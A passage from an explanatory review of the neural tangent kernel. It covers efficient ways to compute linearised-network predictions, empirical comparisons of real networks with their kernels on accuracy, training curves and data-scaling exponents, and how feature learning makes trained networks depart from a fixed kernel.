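If we multiply both sides on the left by the test input's gradient, ∇f(x), and on the right by the labels, y, we get two expressions for the prediction. The right-hand side is the usual kernel formula, because ∇f(x)Jᵀ = k(x)ᵀ. On the left-hand side, (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀy is the parameter change, and multiplying it by ∇f(x) gives its effect on the test output.

For example, a model with one parameter might have gradients of 1 and 0.9 on two training examples. Its kernel matrix is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.81]], which has no inverse. In the parameter form, JᵀJ is the single number 1.81, and the parameter changes by (y₁ + 0.9y₂)/(1.81 + λ). Adding more examples would enlarge the kernel matrix but leave JᵀJ as a single number.

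Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, use both forms to adapt a trained network to a new task. They note that the kernel form usually takes less computation, because most networks have more parameters than training examples.

Random projection makes the parameter form practical. If we shorten each gradient to 4,096 numbers, JᵀJ becomes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that takes 134 megabytes in double precision, however many examples there are. This matrix is a sum with one term per example, so we can build it in a single pass over the data without storing the gradients. For one output on each of ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the sum takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 4 × 10¹⁹ for the exact kernel matrix. Computing and projecting the gradients takes much more work than the sum, and the result has the projection errors described earlier.

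### Multiplying by a matrix that is never built

The second way keeps all the parameters and computes only what conjugate gradients needs, which is products of K with vectors v. The backward and forward derivative passes that gave the kernel block for one pair of inputs also work on the whole dataset at once. The backward pass adds up all the output gradients, weighted by the entries of v, into a single list of P numbers, and the forward pass turns that list into every entry of Kv.

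Novak and colleagues recommend this for kernel regression on datasets whose full matrix is too large to compute. One product takes about as much work as a pass over the data, so the work grows linearly with the number of examples. For the earlier language model with a billion parameters and a million training tokens, a product takes about 10¹⁶ operations, fewer than two ordinary training passes would take. Multiplying by a stored kernel matrix would take 2 × 10²² operations, and the matrix would fill 80 zettabytes.

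Storing the matrix can still be worthwhile for smaller problems. For a fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs, trained on 50,000 examples, multiplying the Jacobians to build the kernel matrix takes as much computation as about 500,000 of these matrix-free products. The structured-derivatives method lowers that figure to about 500. With that method, building the matrix once may be better if the solver needs thousands of steps and there is room to store the matrix's 2 terabytes.

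Maddox and colleagues combined matrix-free products with conjugate gradients for fully connected networks of about 800,000 parameters. They computed predictions and their uncertainties with up to 100,000 data points in under five minutes on a single GPU, and the time grew almost linearly with the number of points. Storing the matrix for 100,000 points would have taken 40 gigabytes in single precision, since it has 10¹⁰ entries.

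### Training the linearised model directly

We can also avoid solving the linear system by training the linearised model with gradient descent, as we would an ordinary network. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* describes such an algorithm.

 The procedure in that 2022 paper has three stages for each batch of examples:

1. Compute the linearised model's outputs from the current parameter change, using a forward derivative pass.
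2. Calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs.
3. Run a backward pass through the original network to turn this derivative into a gradient for the parameters.

The paper's experiments used finite differences instead of a forward derivative pass. This means running the network at two nearby parameter settings, subtracting the outputs and dividing by the size of the step. The procedure works with any differentiable loss, including cross-entropy.

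Each step of training the linearised model takes about five-thirds as many operations as a step of ordinary training. Ordinary training needs about three large matrix multiplications per layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the derivative pass adds two more. The number of steps still depends on the condition number, and gradient descent may take millions of steps to fit the patterns with small eigenvalues. But imitating a network that trained for a limited time does not require fitting them all. Stopping the linearised model after the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, gives the early-stopped prediction directly.

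### Why these shortcuts need a finite network

Both shortcuts need a Jacobian with finitely many columns. The infinite-width NTK describes a network with infinitely many parameters, so JᵀJ would be infinitely large, and there is no actual network to run the backward and forward passes on. Multiplying this kernel matrix by a vector therefore generally requires all N² values, which is why Adlam and colleagues had to compute and store them.

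The sketches of Zandieh and colleagues avoid this by giving each input a finite list of features, but they only approximate the kernel. Even a single kernel value can take much less time to compute for a finite network than for an infinitely wide one. Novak and colleagues timed both kernels for a 20-layer convolutional network with pooling, on pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The infinite-width kernel took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds per value, while the empirical kernel of a network with 128 channels took at most 0.000014 seconds on the same type of GPU.

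### When an inverse is worth computing

One solution α is enough to predict the output on any number of test inputs, as long as the training set and labels stay the same. Factorising the matrix becomes useful when we need to solve many systems with it. For a matrix with 50,000 rows, factorising takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, and each solution then takes only 5 × 10⁹. If each system needs 1,000 steps of conjugate gradients, that method takes 5 × 10¹² operations per system, so factorising takes fewer operations in total for about nine or more systems.

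Studying the influence of training data creates many such problems. The effect of every training example on one test output depends on k(x)ᵀG, where G is the inverse of the kernel matrix with its ridge term, so each new test input requires another solve. For a group S of examples, the removal formula becomes

change in f(x) = −(k(x)ᵀG)_S (G_SS)⁻¹ α_S,

where the subscript S selects the entries for that group. Once we have G, testing the removal of any 100 examples requires solving a system of only 100 equations. One could compare thousands of alternative datasets this way without solving the full system again. If a group contains a large share of the data, it is better to solve the system for the remaining examples, perhaps starting conjugate gradients from the old weights.

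For larger datasets, the inverse of the projected 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can serve the same purpose. After one matrix–vector product for a test input, computing each training example's effect takes about 4,096 multiplications, or roughly 5 × 10⁹ for all 1.3 million ImageNet images. The computed effects are approximate, and least reliable when they depend on small eigenvalues.

None of this helps if we only want to know what a network will learn from one dataset. Training the network itself takes less computation per pass than training the linearised model, and it gives the answer without linearisation error.

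## Do real networks learn what the linearised model predicts?

Wide networks trained on small datasets often learn what the linearised model predicts. On larger image datasets, ordinary convolutional networks usually reach a lower error than their kernels, and in the best-studied case their advantage grows with the amount of data. The answer also depends on what we compare.

### Four kinds of agreement

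A network and its kernel can have the same test accuracy, make the same prediction on each input, follow the same training curve, or improve at the same rate as the dataset grows. Equal accuracy is the weakest evidence, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on up to 40% of them if their mistakes fall on different images. Matching predictions throughout training is the strictest test, and the linearised model's formula implies that they should match. The rate of improvement depends less on the details of one experiment than the other measures do, because it is measured over a range of dataset sizes.

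A kernel that is more accurate than the network also fails as a description of it.

### Test accuracy

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found the first efficient way to compute exact infinite-width kernels for convolutional networks. They applied it to all of CIFAR-10 and compared each kernel with a finite network of the same depth. The networks used neither data augmentation nor batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. The table gives the test accuracies.

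| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels were more accurate than the matching networks at small depths and less accurate at large ones. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points but left the kernel's about the same, so the kernel would have been a poor guide to the value of depth. It was a better guide to the value of pooling, which made both more accurate at every depth. Even kernels fitted to 2,000 images showed the benefit of pooling, and Arora and colleagues suggested using kernels fitted to small datasets to choose between architectures.

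*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) finds that linearised networks do much worse than ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks, but that the match between a task's labels and the starting kernel is a good measure of how hard the task is compared with others.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* adds linearised versions of the finite networks to the comparison. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. All trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared loss. The last column of the table gives the results when the finite networks could also use a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping.

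| Architecture | Network, small learning rate | Linearised network | Infinite-width kernel | Network, all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 55.9% | 66.8% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 68.6% (training incomplete) | 77.0% | 82.4% |

The fully connected kernel was 12 percentage points more accurate than the corresponding finite network, mostly because each trained network's outputs still depend partly on its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 of these networks raised accuracy to 58.1%, almost the same as the kernel's.

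Averaging did not make the convolutional networks match their kernels. Without pooling, an average of linearised networks scored 65.5%, close to the kernel's 66.8%, but an average of ordinary networks scored 71.3%. Linearisation therefore lowered the score by about 6 points. With pooling, the average of ordinary networks scored 85.2%, 8 points above the kernel.

Large learning rates and weight decay break the theory's assumptions. Above a critical learning rate, the linearised model diverges. A real network can still train at a somewhat higher rate by moving to parameters where the loss is less sharply curved, but the linearised model can't, because its loss has the same curvature everywhere. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, whereas the kernel's ridge term pulls them towards their initial values.

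These changes had the largest effect on the convolutional network without pooling. Weight decay and early stopping raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, and a larger learning rate raised it to 77.5%. Together they took the network from 6 points below its kernel to 11 points above. The fully connected network's accuracy rose from 46.2% to 55.4%, which brought it closer to its kernel's, even though the same changes had broken the conditions under which the two should agree. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network behaves like its linearisation.

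### Predictions on individual inputs

In 2019, Lee and colleagues found that individual outputs of the network and the linearised model agreed closely, but they tested this mostly on a few hundred images. Arora and colleagues proved that when a sufficiently wide ReLU network is trained by gradient flow on the squared loss, its final prediction for any test input of length 1 is very likely to be within a chosen distance ε of the kernel's. The required width grows as a polynomial in the number of training examples and in 1/λ_min, so ill-conditioned problems need wider networks. The theorem also assumes that the network's output is multiplied by a small constant, which keeps its initial outputs close to zero.

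*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this theorem on networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units. They simulated 1,000 examples with 15 inputs each, trained on two-thirds of them, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The average root-mean-square test error was 0.207 for the one-layer network and 0.192 for the two-layer one, compared with 0.063 for the matching kernels. These errors imply that the one-layer network's predictions differed from its kernel's by at least 0.144 on average, on data where the targets have a standard deviation of about 1.

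Adding the second layer cut the network's error by 7%, but it barely changed the error of two versions of the NTK and raised the error of a third version by 3%.

It is not clear how much of this disagreement comes from linearisation. Liu and colleagues drew their targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the one-layer NTK, so the kernel was the ideal predictor for these data. That made the kernel's error unusually low, although a network that satisfied the theorem's conditions would have had the same advantage. Liu and colleagues also compared the kernel's fully trained solution with networks stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 epochs, which may not have finished learning the slowest patterns.

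The networks' initial outputs are another possible cause of the gap. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that in the kernel regime, non-zero initial outputs make networks generalise worse, especially when the inputs have many dimensions. But they cannot explain the whole gap. With the theory's standard initialization, the kernel can fit the initial outputs at least as easily as the targets, so they would raise the error from 0.063 to at most about 0.089.

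Liu and colleagues also make a less convincing argument. A kernel derived from untrained networks predicted about as well as the NTK, which they say should be impossible if the theorem holds, because untrained networks have learned nothing. But regression with that kernel uses the labels, and Arora and colleagues explain that this regression describes a wide network in which only the last layer trains.

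### Training curves

On simple problems, the curves of real networks match those of the linearised model well. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with networks of width 64 to 512 and a smooth target function of five inputs. After a short initial period, the gap between the network's predictions and the infinite-width kernel's shrank during training, and it was consistently smaller for wider networks. The wider networks' test errors also approached the kernel's.

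On a larger image task, the starting kernel tracked the network's test error for only about the first 1% of training. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran trained a Myrtle network to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 CIFAR-5m images. The network had the same type of convolutional design as the Myrtle kernel, with 64 channels in its first layer. The network and its starting kernel had similar test errors for about 140 training steps, or half a pass through the data. The errors then diverged, and training continued for more than 11,000 further steps.

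Vyas and colleagues also recomputed the kernel at many points during training and used each version to fit the whole training set from scratch. The kernel's test error stayed almost constant until the two curves separated. It then fell steadily until the experiment ended, when the network's training error was below 5%.

Earlier studies had concluded that the kernel changes rapidly for a few epochs and then slows down. Vyas and colleagues saw no such transition when they plotted both error and time on logarithmic scales. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because steady improvement on logarithmic scales means that each halving of the error takes more steps than the last. But the later changes still matter, so freezing the kernel after a few epochs would not be enough.

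### Improvement with more data

The test error of many models falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and β is the scaling exponent. For the dogs-and-horses task, Vyas and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the empirical kernel at the start of training. Training used the same optimiser settings for all three models and stopped at each model's lowest test error.

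A difference in exponents matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy because its effect grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose a network and an infinite-width kernel with these exponents both have 10% error at 1,000 examples.

| Training examples | Network error | Kernel error | Data the kernel needs to match the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | the same amount |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 2.8 times as much |
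| 100,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 7.6 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 21 times as much |

If the kernel instead had the network's exponent and an error 30% higher, it would need about 2.4 times as much data at every dataset size. Because its exponent is smaller, the multiple it needs grows with the dataset. Using 21 times as much data would also make the kernel matrix more than 400 times as large.

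Comparing accuracy at a single dataset size can mislead for the same reason. On this task, the network had no advantage over the infinite-width kernel at the smallest sizes, so an experiment with a few hundred images would not have shown the difference.

The network kept its advantage in most of the variations that Vyas and colleagues tried:

| Change to the network or its training | Network's exponent |
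|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 |

A second task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, gave similar results with a five-layer convolutional network. The exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the empirical kernel at initialisation.

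The exception was the run with the lowest learning rate, where the network's exponent of 0.204 was slightly below the infinite-width kernel's. Of these runs, it was the closest to the gradient flow that the theory assumes. Much of the network's advantage on this task therefore seems to depend on taking reasonably large steps, even though the usual learning rate was low enough for the linearised model to converge. On a small synthetic task, however, the network still beat both kernels when the learning rate was so low that reducing it further made no difference. Nobody has settled whether the same holds for real images, because training at such low rates takes too much computation.

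Other researchers have found that the scaling curves of kernels and networks have similar shapes. *Spectral Reach* notes this resemblance but calls the role of feature learning in it an open question. Both curves can follow power laws with different exponents, as they do here.

### Very wide networks

If widening a network makes it behave more like its kernel, and the kernel is less accurate, then widening it must eventually reduce accuracy. Vyas and colleagues observed this with 4,000 training images. As they widened the Myrtle network, its error first fell and then rose towards the infinite-width kernel's error. The rise was clearer on the house-number task, where they used 1,000 images and could reach a width of 4,096. The error of the empirical kernel at initialisation fell steadily towards the same limit as width increased.

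Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which this transition begins. They trained fully connected networks on small image datasets with the cross-entropy loss and measured how much the trace of the kernel matrix grew during training, relative to its starting value. In wide enough networks, this relative growth fell roughly as width^−0.8 with three layers and width^−0.7 with four, so doubling the width reduced it by about 40%.

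The decline began at a width of about 500 for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and at about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. At around the same width, the kernel's effective rank, a measure of how many eigenvectors contribute substantially to learning, usually stopped rising. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the largest that fully supports feature learning. They note that the feed-forward layers of some large language models are more than ten times as wide.

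That comparison does not show that large language models train like kernels. Lee and colleagues found that the linearisation error grows with the dataset, so a width that is large for a small image dataset may be small for a language model's training data. The kernel may also still be changing a good deal at the transition, which marks where its relative growth starts to shrink. The trace is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors could rotate without changing it.

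Nikolaou and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on scaling exponents alone. In their experiments, the test loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 both when they widened the network and when they added data, even though the kernel's effective rank rose with width and fell with more data.

### Did poor tuning handicap the kernels?

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* reports that regularised whitening of the images, which evens out the strength of different pixel patterns, raised the accuracy of the kernel with pooling from 77.0% to 83.2%. Finite networks also improved with whitening, reaching 83.8% to 84.9% depending on their weight scaling. With whitening applied to both, the gap is less than 2 points, so the larger gaps in early experiments partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data.

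Data augmentation is harder to use with a kernel, because every altered image adds rows to the matrix. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* avoids this by fitting separate kernel models to differently altered copies of the dataset and averaging their predictions. With 32 copies and whitening, the kernel with pooling reached 83.7% accuracy, while the best finite network trained on altered images, without whitening, reached 86.7%. Adlam and colleagues' kernels, fitted to a million altered images, also did worse than comparable networks.

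Poor tuning is a less plausible explanation for the difference in scaling exponents. Vyas and colleagues solved the kernel equations directly with the best ridge term, but this gave a higher test error than training the kernel model with early stopping. The kernels already used double precision, and switching the network to it lowered the network's error at 64,000 images from 4.12% to 3.99%, so numerical precision had not favoured the network. Subtracting the network's initial outputs, which the theory takes to be zero, left its error almost unchanged at 4.15%.

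If we tune a kernel's preprocessing and ridge term to maximise its own accuracy, we learn how good kernel methods can be, but not whether the linearised model predicts a particular network. To test that, we need to train both on the same data with the same procedure.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

An empirical kernel computed after training, or "after-kernel", does much better. To test one, researchers keep only the trained network's gradients and use them to fit the labels again by kernel regression. When Vyas and colleagues trained a network and fitted its after-kernel on the same number of examples, the two had almost the same test error at every dataset size, even when they fitted the kernel to fresh examples.

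The after-kernel depends on how much data the network has seen. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images, then fitted each kernel to only 500 images. The test error kept falling as the network's training set grew. They also fixed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images and varied only the number of examples used to fit it. The error then fell with exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the starting kernel's 0.185, although the kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000. A fixed after-kernel already contains much of what the network learned, so new examples improve it less, and it improves more slowly than a network that can keep changing its kernel.

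*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports even better results on small datasets. Across 121 classification datasets from the UCI collection, most with fewer than 5,000 examples, after-kernels averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for a fixed NTK and 79.4% for neural networks. On simulated data with 1,000 training examples, after-kernels also had lower error than the networks they came from.

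The UCI comparison probably overstates the after-kernels' accuracy. Schwab and colleagues tried networks of five depths and five widths with several learning rates, and reported the kernel's highest test accuracy for each dataset. With 100 test examples, chance typically moves an accuracy of 80% up or down by 4 points, so picking the best of many settings can raise the reported accuracy by several points. The result still fits other work on small datasets. *Neural Lineage* (2024) notes that linear approximations have matched or beaten the full networks in many experiments with few examples.

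Schwab and colleagues also trained the kernel directly, without first training the network to fit the labels. They adjusted the parameters to minimise an estimate of the kernel's test error. This estimate is the average of αᵢ² divided by the square of the average Gᵢᵢ, and it closely resembles the leave-one-out error, which is the average of (αᵢ/Gᵢᵢ)². The method scored 85.5% on the UCI datasets, slightly above the after-kernels, with settings chosen in the same favourable way. The result shows that a kernel with adjustable parameters can learn well, but it does not describe ordinary training.

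After-kernels cannot replace training in the way the original formula was meant to, because we have to train the network to obtain one. Some recent work therefore uses the kernel for narrower purposes. *Kernel Reboot* (2026), which studies networks that represent images as functions of position, notes that infinite-width kernels can perform quite poorly and turns to finite kernels that change with the data and the stage of training. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a physics application, computes the empirical kernel at selected stages of training and uses it only to describe how the network behaves near those stages.

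## What does a fixed kernel leave out?

A fixed kernel leaves out feature learning, the change in what a network's hidden units respond to. The gradients in the kernel depend on the hidden units, so when training changes those units, it also changes how strongly examples influence one another. This is why kernels taken from trained networks predict much better than kernels taken at the start of training.

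### How hidden units change the kernel

A small example is a network with two inputs and four ReLU units. Its output is the sum of the units' activations, each weighted by +1 or −1, divided by √4. The units' incoming weights start at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so no direction is favored. The kernel for two input points x and x′ is the average of the four units' contributions. A unit that is active on both points contributes the product of its two activations plus x · x′, and any other unit contributes zero.

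The input p = (1, 1) shares its first coordinate with q = (1, −1) and its second with r = (−1, 1). At the start, K(p, q) and K(p, r) are both 0.25, and each input has a kernel value of 1.5 with itself. Fitting a label of 1 on p would therefore raise the output by 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.17 at both q and r.

Suppose the labels depend only on the first coordinate, and training turns the unit at (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the unit at (0, −1) to (−1, 0). K(p, q) rises to 0.5 and K(p, r) falls to zero, while the diagonal values stay at 1.5. Fitting p now raises the output by 0.33 at q and has no effect at r. With the frozen kernel, fitting p would still change the outputs at q and r equally, and learning to distinguish the two points would take more training examples.

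### Lazy training depends on scale

Hidden units can turn like this only if the parameters move far enough. How far the parameters move depends on the scale of the network's output, which is why Chizat and colleagues could produce lazy training without a wide network.

To fit the labels, the outputs have to change by ‖y − f₀‖. If the Jacobian has size ‖J‖, this takes a parameter change of about ‖y − f₀‖/‖J‖. Over that distance the Jacobian itself changes by the distance times ‖H‖, the size of the second derivatives. As a fraction of ‖J‖, the change is about

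c = ‖y − f₀‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖².

Training is lazy if c is far below 1. Multiplying the network's output by a factor α multiplies both J and H by α, which gives

c = ‖y − αf₀‖ · ‖H‖ / (α‖J‖²).

If the output starts at zero, c falls in proportion to 1/α.

The earlier two-parameter network, a·tanh(wx), shows the effect. We subtract its starting output so that it begins at zero, multiply the result by α, and change the parameters so that the linearised model outputs 1 at input 1.

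| α | Distance the parameters move | Real output at input 1 | Change in K(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.074 | +25% |
| 10 | 0.115 | 1.013 | +5% |
| 100 | 0.0115 | 1.001 | +0.5% |

The network has one hidden unit in every row, so its width cannot explain the difference.

Ordinary design choices also set this scale. In a ReLU network with q layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the starting weights by s has the same effect as setting α to s^q. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network is therefore equivalent to setting α = 8, as long as the output still starts near zero. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues' bound on the linearisation error grows with the square of the number of training steps, so keeping the same guarantee for ten times as many steps requires an α 100 times as large.

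Chizat and colleagues varied the size of a network's starting weights to control how lazy its training was, meaning how little the weights changed. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on labels produced by a smaller network with three hidden units. When the inputs had two dimensions and the starting weights were small, the units turned towards the smaller network's three directions. When the starting weights were large, the network fitted the data with its units barely moving. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the linearised model's error. Convolutional image classifiers also became less accurate as their training became lazier. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training probably does not explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

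### Wide networks that still learn features

A network with n hidden units adds up their contributions and scales the sum to get its output. The scaling determines how much each contribution has to change. If the network divides the sum by √n and all the changes push the output in the same direction, each contribution needs to change by only about 1/√n to move the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. If the network divides by n instead, each contribution has to change by about 1, regardless of the number of units.

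Chizat and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth units with independent random weights and an average output of zero. The expected value of c is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(nb), where b is the factor in front of the sum. Both terms approach zero as n grows if b = 1/√n, but the second stays at 1 if b = 1/n.

Dividing by n leads to the mean-field limit. It also shrinks each unit's gradient by a factor of n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to the width. In the limit, theorists track the distribution of the units' weights instead of individual units, much as physicists describe a gas by its density. A partial differential equation describes how this distribution changes during training. The kernel is an average over the distribution, so it changes too.

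This limit has no closed-form prediction like the one for a fixed kernel, because the units determine the outputs, which in turn determine how the units move. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review methods that solve for the units and outputs together. They note that whether networks switch sharply from lazy training to feature learning depends on the model.

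Deeper networks need a suitable scale for every layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, in 2021. It sets the starting weights and learning rates so that the activations in each hidden layer change by a finite amount however wide the network is. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer. µP also lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

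An infinitely wide network can therefore have a fixed kernel or a changing one, depending on how its designers scale it.

### A target with one hidden direction

The advantage of feature learning is easiest to calculate when the labels depend on a single unknown direction. Let the inputs be random points on a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, with a radius of 10 so that each coordinate has a variance of 1. Let v be a unit vector, let z = v · x, and let the label be

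y = z + (z³ − 2.94z)/2.34.

The constants make the linear and cubic parts uncorrelated and give each a variance of 1. The labels contain no noise.

Kernel regression adds up N functions K(x, xᵢ) that do not depend on the labels, so they cannot be tailored to v. The cubic part of the label belongs to the family of cubic polynomials on the sphere that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. This family has 171,600 dimensions, because there are 102 × 101 × 100/6 = 171,700 products of three coordinates and 100 combinations of them reduce to linear functions on the sphere. The N kernel functions can cover at most N of those dimensions, so averaged over all directions v, they capture at most N/171,600 of the cubic part's variance. For large d the family has about d³/6 dimensions, so the number of examples needed to capture a fixed fraction of that variance grows as d³.

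Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved a more general result in *Linearized Two-Layers Neural Networks in High Dimension* (2019). They assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, where d is large, and that the kernel is rotation-symmetric, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. If the number of examples lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and is not too close to either end, a kernel method can learn at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. With d = 100, between 10,000 and a million examples are enough for the quadratic part but not for the cubic part, though these numbers are only a guide because the theorem describes the limit of large d. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-symmetric because the network's Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but convolutional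 kernels are not rotation-symmetric.

The problem is easier for a network that can change the direction of its hidden units' incoming weights. If the network's outputs start near zero, the first gradient step moves each ReLU unit's incoming weights in proportion to the average of y·x over the inputs on which the unit is active. For this target, the expected value of that average is a multiple of v, so, apart from sampling noise, all the units turn towards v or −v. Once they line up with v, the network only has to fit a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients.

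The table compares the kernel's upper limit with a simplified version of this process. The simplified version estimates v by averaging y·x over the whole dataset, then fits a cubic along the estimated direction. The percentages are shares of the cubic part's variance.

| Training examples | Fixed kernel, at most | Direction estimated first, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 5.8% | 95% |
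| 100,000 | 58% | 99% |

The shortcut works because the label has a linear part. For a purely cubic label, the average of y·x would be zero apart from noise, and the first step would give no information about v. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, explains a model by Rubin and collaborators in which a network similarly uses an easy linear part to learn a harder cubic one. The model's hidden weights at first point equally in all directions. At a sharp transition, groups of units line up with the useful direction. Rubin and collaborators connect this transition to grokking, in which a network's test accuracy suddenly jumps long after it has fitted the training data.

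The kernel's disadvantage is also smaller on many real datasets than in this comparison. Images, for example, vary much more in some directions than in others, so a kernel has fewer important directions to cover.

Not every change in the hidden units helps. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) studied two-layer networks whose targets depend on a few hidden directions. It split the first layer's weights into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them. Training also changed the perpendicular part, which added variance to the network's representation and made it generalise worse. In simulations with ReLU units, freezing the directions of the perpendicular part improved generalisation. The best network for such a target would learn features only along the directions the target depends on, but training has to discover those directions.

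### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how quickly the kernel changes in practical image classifiers. In their main experiments, they trained a 20-layer residual network normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 up to a chosen point, linearised it there, and then trained the linearised model. This tests how good the kernel has become by that point.

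Within three or four epochs, the kernel outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. Linearising the network after 15% to 45% of the training time matched the result of full training.

Fort and colleagues also copied partly trained networks and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same region of low error, and the error rose little along a straight line between their final parameters. The kernel therefore changed fastest while training was still settling on a region.

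After this early period, the kernel kept changing at a constant speed. Vyas and colleagues did not see this transition on logarithmic scales.

Fort and colleagues measured the speed with a "kernel distance", which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two kernel matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not affect the distance. This measure can understate important changes. In the four-unit network above, training doubled K(p, q) and reduced K(p, r) to zero, but the large diagonal values stayed the same, so the kernel distance for the three inputs is only 0.017 and the trace did not change at all.

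### Learned features in the kernel's eigenvectors

If training adapts the kernel to the task, the kernel's eigenvectors may reveal what the network has learned. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested this idea for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the examples, so we can compare it directly with a feature present in only some of them.

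The first test was addition modulo 29, which works like adding hours on a 29-hour clock. Researchers already know how a small network solves this problem. Its first layer represents the numbers a and b by sine and cosine waves, and its second layer combines them into waves of a + b and a − b. There are 28 waves for each of a, b, a + b and a − b, with a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies.

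In a trained network with 512 hidden units, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. Each group of 56 is the right size for two families. Lin scored the overlap between each group and each family on a scale where 28 means a perfect match. The first group scored 27.54 for the waves of a, and the second scored 26.53 for the waves of a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

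Only the second group is evidence of feature learning. The first group already matched the waves of a and b before training, which Lin traces to the structure of the kernel. The second group had little overlap with the waves of a + b at the start, but the overlap rose during training, fastest at about the time the network's test accuracy began its sudden jump.

A one-layer transformer gave similar results. It used only a few frequencies, which depended on the random initialization, so the kernel had to recover those specific frequencies. In the run Lin describes in detail, the transformer used frequencies 1 and 12. For the weights of several layers, the top five eigenvectors matched the waves of a and b at those frequencies, with scores of 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4.

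Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters. Storing a Jacobian for even 1,000 examples, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin instead used Lanczos iteration, which finds the top k eigenvectors from about 2k matrix-free products, like those in conjugate gradients. The model computes its outputs by multiplying its last hidden layer by a single matrix, so Lin could also replace the output kernel with a smaller one for that layer. On short passages from children's stories, the eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the model's activations did.

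Lin announced in *Progress Report* (November 2026) that this programme was no longer a priority, after an attempt to explain the modular-addition result with mean-field theory. Lin had hoped to test whether two patterns from that case would appear more widely: a gap that opens in the eigenvalues once the network has learned the waves of a + b, and eigenvectors that rotate towards the learned features. The published evidence comes from two small networks with known solutions and one small language model, so the method was still far from a general tool.

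### Following every hidden unit

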